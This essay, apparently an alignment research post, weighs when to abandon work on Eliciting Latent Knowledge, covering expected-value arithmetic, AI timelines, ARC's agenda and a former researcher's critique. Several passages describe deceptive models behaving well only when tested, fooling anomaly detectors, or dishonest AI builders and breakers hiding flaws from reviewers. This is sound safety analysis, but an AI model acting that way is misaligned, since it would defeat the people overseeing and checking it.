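Feyerabend was right that the record doesn't contain a time limit. But someone who has to assign researchers only needs to know whether those people could do more good elsewhere, which they can estimate without proving that a programme is hopeless.

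### What another year is worth

Suppose that:

- there is a 37% chance that ELK is solvable, which is where the contest left someone who started at even odds and was very unsure of the success rate
- if it is solvable, a team has a 2% chance of solving it in any year
- a solution would do as much good as 500 years of researchers' time on the best alternative work

The expected value of one more year is then 0.37 × 0.02 × 500 = 3.7 researcher-years. The project is worth continuing if the team has three people, but not if it has five.

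The 2% chance applies to a particular team, so we can't simply add people until we reach 3.7. If doubling a team of three raises its yearly chance from 2% to 3%, the extra three people use three researcher-years each year but add only 0.37 × 0.01 × 500 = 1.85, so they should work on something else.

Each year of failure lowers the value of the next. After 20 more years without a solution, the chance of solvability would be 28% and another year would be worth 2.8 researcher-years, less than the three it would take, so the team of three should have stopped by then. The case for stopping is stronger if we don't know the success rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 3.9% or 0.1% a year, which still averages 2%. After 20 years of failure, the chance of solvability is then 30% instead of 28%, but another year is worth only 1.9 researcher-years, because the failures are mostly evidence that a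 solution, if there is one, is hard to find. It can therefore make sense to stop working on a problem that is quite likely to be solvable.

A calculation for a single year undervalues work that can't succeed until several years of groundwork are complete. For such work, it is better to estimate the value and cost of the whole plan and check at intervals whether the groundwork is on schedule.

### If an impossibility proof would also be valuable

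The calculation so far leaves out the value of finding out that ELK is unsolvable. Suppose the team has a 1% chance each year of proving this if it is true, and that a proof is worth 200 researcher-years. This adds 0.63 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.3, so the total rises from 3.7 to 5.0 and a team of five just about breaks even.

If the proof were worth 1,000 researcher-years, the total would be 10 however likely the problem was to be solvable, because 2% of 500 and 1% of 1,000 are both 10. Failures would then give the team no reason to stop unless they also lowered its estimates of the two success rates. Christiano hoped for this situation when he counted an explanation of why alignment is impossible as a kind of victory.

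A proof's value depends largely on what people would do differently because of it. If it would only spare five people another ten years on the same formulation, it is worth about 50 researcher-years and adds just 0.3 to the total. A proof that stopped developers from relying on an unsafe method could be worth far more. A narrow proof may change very little. For example, the 2026 theorem for ELK covers none of the six categories of prizewinning proposals.

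### Deadlines

A solution to ELK is much less useful if it arrives after AI that people can't oversee. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

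Others expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Suppose that a solution found in 2027 is worthless unless developers can apply it before such AI arrives. The 3.7 researchers then become:

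| Forecast | When developers could apply the solution | Chance that it is too late | Researchers justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Any time | 0% | 3.7 |
| Erdil | End of 2028 | About 20% | 3.0 |
| Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | More than 50% | Fewer than 1.9 |
| AI Futures Project | End of 2027 | 35–65% | 1.3–2.4 |

The length of the whole project matters more than this discount on a single year. With until the end of 2040 to work, the team has a 25% chance of solving ELK if it is solvable, and a 9% chance overall. With only 2027, those chances fall to 2% and 0.7%. A plan that needs ten years of groundwork is therefore reasonable if Erdil's median forecast is right, but nearly pointless if the AI Futures Project's is.

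A deadline can affect the alternatives too. If the team's other option is another long theoretical project, the deadline reduces the value of both and may leave the choice unchanged. It favours switching when the alternative, such as improving the monitoring of AI systems already in use, would produce results quickly.

People can also extend the deadline. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. He wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Ten extra years would raise the team's chance of solving ELK, if it is solvable, from 2% to about 20%. Someone who shares his forecast might therefore do more for ELK by arguing for a pause than by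 looking for another proposal.

### How ARC changed course

ARC, which posed ELK, wrote in 2024 that it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its ELK report. It had kept the goal but stopped looking for a training loss that favours the honest reporter.

| Period | What ARC was looking for | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | A training loss that favours the direct translator | Counterexamples to every proposal |
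| From 2022 | Formal explanations of a model's behaviour, and a way to notice when it looks good for an unusual reason | No complete formal language, and no precise statement of the anomaly test |
| 2024 | Estimates of how often a model does something very rare | Better than plain sampling, but no better than searching for inputs that cause the behaviour |
| 2025 | Estimates from a network's structure that are at least as good as sampling | Success with some random networks |
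| 2026 | Ways to record structure as training creates it | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |

In 2025, ARC adopted a benchmark that made its progress easier to judge. *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. ARC now compares them with sampling, which means running a model on random inputs and averaging the results.

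Sampling is impractical for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each of which occurs on one input in a million. The catastrophe then occurs on one input in 10<sup>18</sup>, so we would need about that many samples to see it once. If an estimator could detect from the model's structure that the failures are independent, it could measure each one separately and multiply the results, using about three million samples.

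ARC wants its estimators to be mechanistic, so they can't use past behaviour to predict outputs on new inputs. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. Sampling gives an average of 1. If a mechanistic estimator's only other information is a rough argument that the average is 0, it uses the hundred known outputs and an average of 0 for the rest. Its estimate therefore stays close to 0 until someone explains why the network keeps outputting 1. The method is meant to be this cautious because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that developers try.

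The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that this caution need not reduce accuracy. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, about as long as the network's own description, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. ARC requires the explanation to help with randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply state the answer. For practical use, developers would also have to find the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

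ARC has such estimators for some problems about random objects, including simple networks with random weights. As of 2025, it had no solution for random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights, and had made only partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where one layer is trained. Random weights are a convenient place to start, but any deception would be in structure that training creates.

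Sampling itself meets the benchmark's requirements for speed and accuracy. Only the word "mechanistic" excludes it, and ARC has no formal definition of that word. In practice, ARC can avoid this problem by aiming to do clearly better than sampling.

### A red flag without a date

A researcher's personal account of the work, published by the Alignment Research Center in June 2026, describes the current plan. Developers would watch a model's training for new structure, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate.

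Anomaly detection is now optional and "mostly on the back burner". It was ARC's most direct route back to ELK, because it was meant to tell footage of a real diamond from footage of a hacked camera. The researcher writes that nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture, though some colleagues are still optimistic. Without it, the plan needs some other way to recognise a catastrophe, and a model smarter than the detector might fool it as the thief fools the camera.

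This pause looks sensible, because ARC can't define an unusual reason for good behaviour until it can describe the usual reasons, and the estimators are meant to describe them. But an organisation can also put off its hardest question indefinitely by pausing like this.

In the same account, ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. It says good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This is unusually candid, but it has the weakness Feyerabend identified, because ARC doesn't say how long the failure has to continue. ARC's general policy, which is no more specific, is to keep to similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about their tractability or grows enough to branch out.

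A usable rule would specify a test, a deadline and a consequence. For instance, ARC could decide to move half of the people on the problem to something else if no single method explains three different small trained networks by the end of 2027. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them before the results are in.

### Matolcsi's doubts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its agenda. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is the first of three posts explaining why. He noticed that his colleagues often put off the hardest questions, saying they would return to them after solving the problem of "empirical regularities", which they weren't making progress on either.

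An empirical regularity is a pattern a model has learned from its data. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains this any further. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever we test it, it can't be used to detect deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

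Explaining too much is also a problem. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the best explanation might then spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't encode, and never reach the deception.

Matolcsi reports that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. If success is worth 500 researcher-years, those odds justify spending 50–100 researcher-years, or five people for 10 to 20 years. He put the chance at about zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but he feared that with stakes this high, any higher estimate would have led him to stay.

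He was right that this can happen. If success were worth 50,000 researcher-years, a 0.1% chance of it would justify as much work as a 10% chance when success is worth 500. But other safety projects address the same stakes. If we compare a solution with what the same people could achieve elsewhere, as in the calculation above, a tiny chance of success no longer automatically justifies the work, and we don't need to round it down to zero.

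Matolcsi also said what would change his mind. He would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that explained several small networks doing different algorithmic tasks. If ARC could explain only one such task, he would want to look at the details first. This is close to a stopping rule, and because it came from a critic, ARC can't be accused of choosing an easy test.

In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC replied under the post that the organisation now had much clearer answers. In 2025 it was willing to accept some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as regularities that need no explanation. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept unexplained regularities only in data from outside. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning, more accurately than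 it could by playing out a set of games.

The commenter called the new answers bolder and more falsifiable, and hoped they would make ARC succeed or fail faster. For Lakatos, a progressive programme must make new predictions and have some of them confirmed. ARC has replaced an excuse with a prediction, but has not yet shown that the prediction is true for trained networks.

Matolcsi writes in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that he was sceptical of ARC's agenda from the beginning. He told himself that either ARC would convince him or he would show the agenda didn't work and free his colleagues for other projects. Within about six months, the same arguments kept recurring. After eight months, visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He stayed for another seven months, largely because he was afraid he wouldn't find other work, and then received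 offers from the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute.

A former colleague disputed part of this account, saying that the disagreement depended on fine details several layers into the argument. Matolcsi answered that friends with no background came up with the same objections within minutes. He also conceded that he couldn't tell whether ARC's replies were self-delusion or sound arguments he had failed to understand. Either way, he had stopped learning from the exchange, which was a good reason for him to leave but weak evidence about whether ARC should stop.

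### Going back to rejected proposals

A team about to abandon a problem should first look again at the simple proposals it rejected early. The commenter on Demski's post who complained of contorted solutions thought that researchers give up too soon on simple proposals, including plain reinforcement learning. Unlike someone who has to choose a method tomorrow, a researcher can often reduce the doubts about a proposal before acting on them.

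Demski thinks of the game as a search through a tree of possibilities. A counterexample makes one branch less promising, but researchers who get stuck elsewhere should come back to it. Some counterexamples are too improbable to matter. If a plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, it fails about once in 1,000 tries, which may be far too often. With a billion coins, the chance of failure is small enough to ignore.

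The commenter accepted Demski's point that any bias lies in how people play the game, but they still disagreed about experiments. Demski doubted that researchers can learn much about far more capable models by testing current ones, and compared this to judging the landscape beyond the next hill from this side of it.

ARC acknowledges that its worst-case method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

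A long run of worst-case failures can therefore justify giving up the search for a guarantee, but it does not justify giving up every method that lacks one. The log's column of assumptions shows which rejections depend on something an experiment could test. Suppose two people can test such an assumption in six months, and there is a 5% chance that the result revives a method worth 100 researcher-years. The test takes one researcher-year and has an expected value of five researcher-years.

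### Automated builders and breakers

If AI agents could take over the loop, a human team might reasonably stop much earlier. The best evidence so far comes from tasks that are easier to check. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a 2026 project at Anthropic in which teams of five Claude agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them for up to 48 hours.

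The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

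An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, the money for 3.7 researchers would pay for about 140 agents, not counting the computers the agents use for training.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure them and so show whether a method works. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In ELK, a person has to judge whether a counterexample is plausible and whether the model really knew the answer, and an agent could exploit mistakes in that judgement.

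Agents can already do the parts of the loop that somebody has stated exactly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is precise enough for an AI prover to attempt. ARC's estimation problems are nearly precise enough, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks. People would still have to check that a winning estimator isn't effectively sampling.

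For ELK as a whole, AI breakers are safer to use than AI builders. People can examine a breaker's counterexample themselves, so it doesn't matter whether the breaker is honest. They can trust a builder's proposal only as much as they trust the search for flaws in it, and a dishonest builder could include a flaw that nobody else would find.

A breaker that reports no counterexample is harder to interpret. Developers could give it proposals with known flaws and measure how many it finds. But people can already recognise those flaws, and a dishonest breaker could report all of them while withholding a new one. To rule that out, developers would need to know whether the breaker was reporting everything it knew, which would require a solution to ELK.
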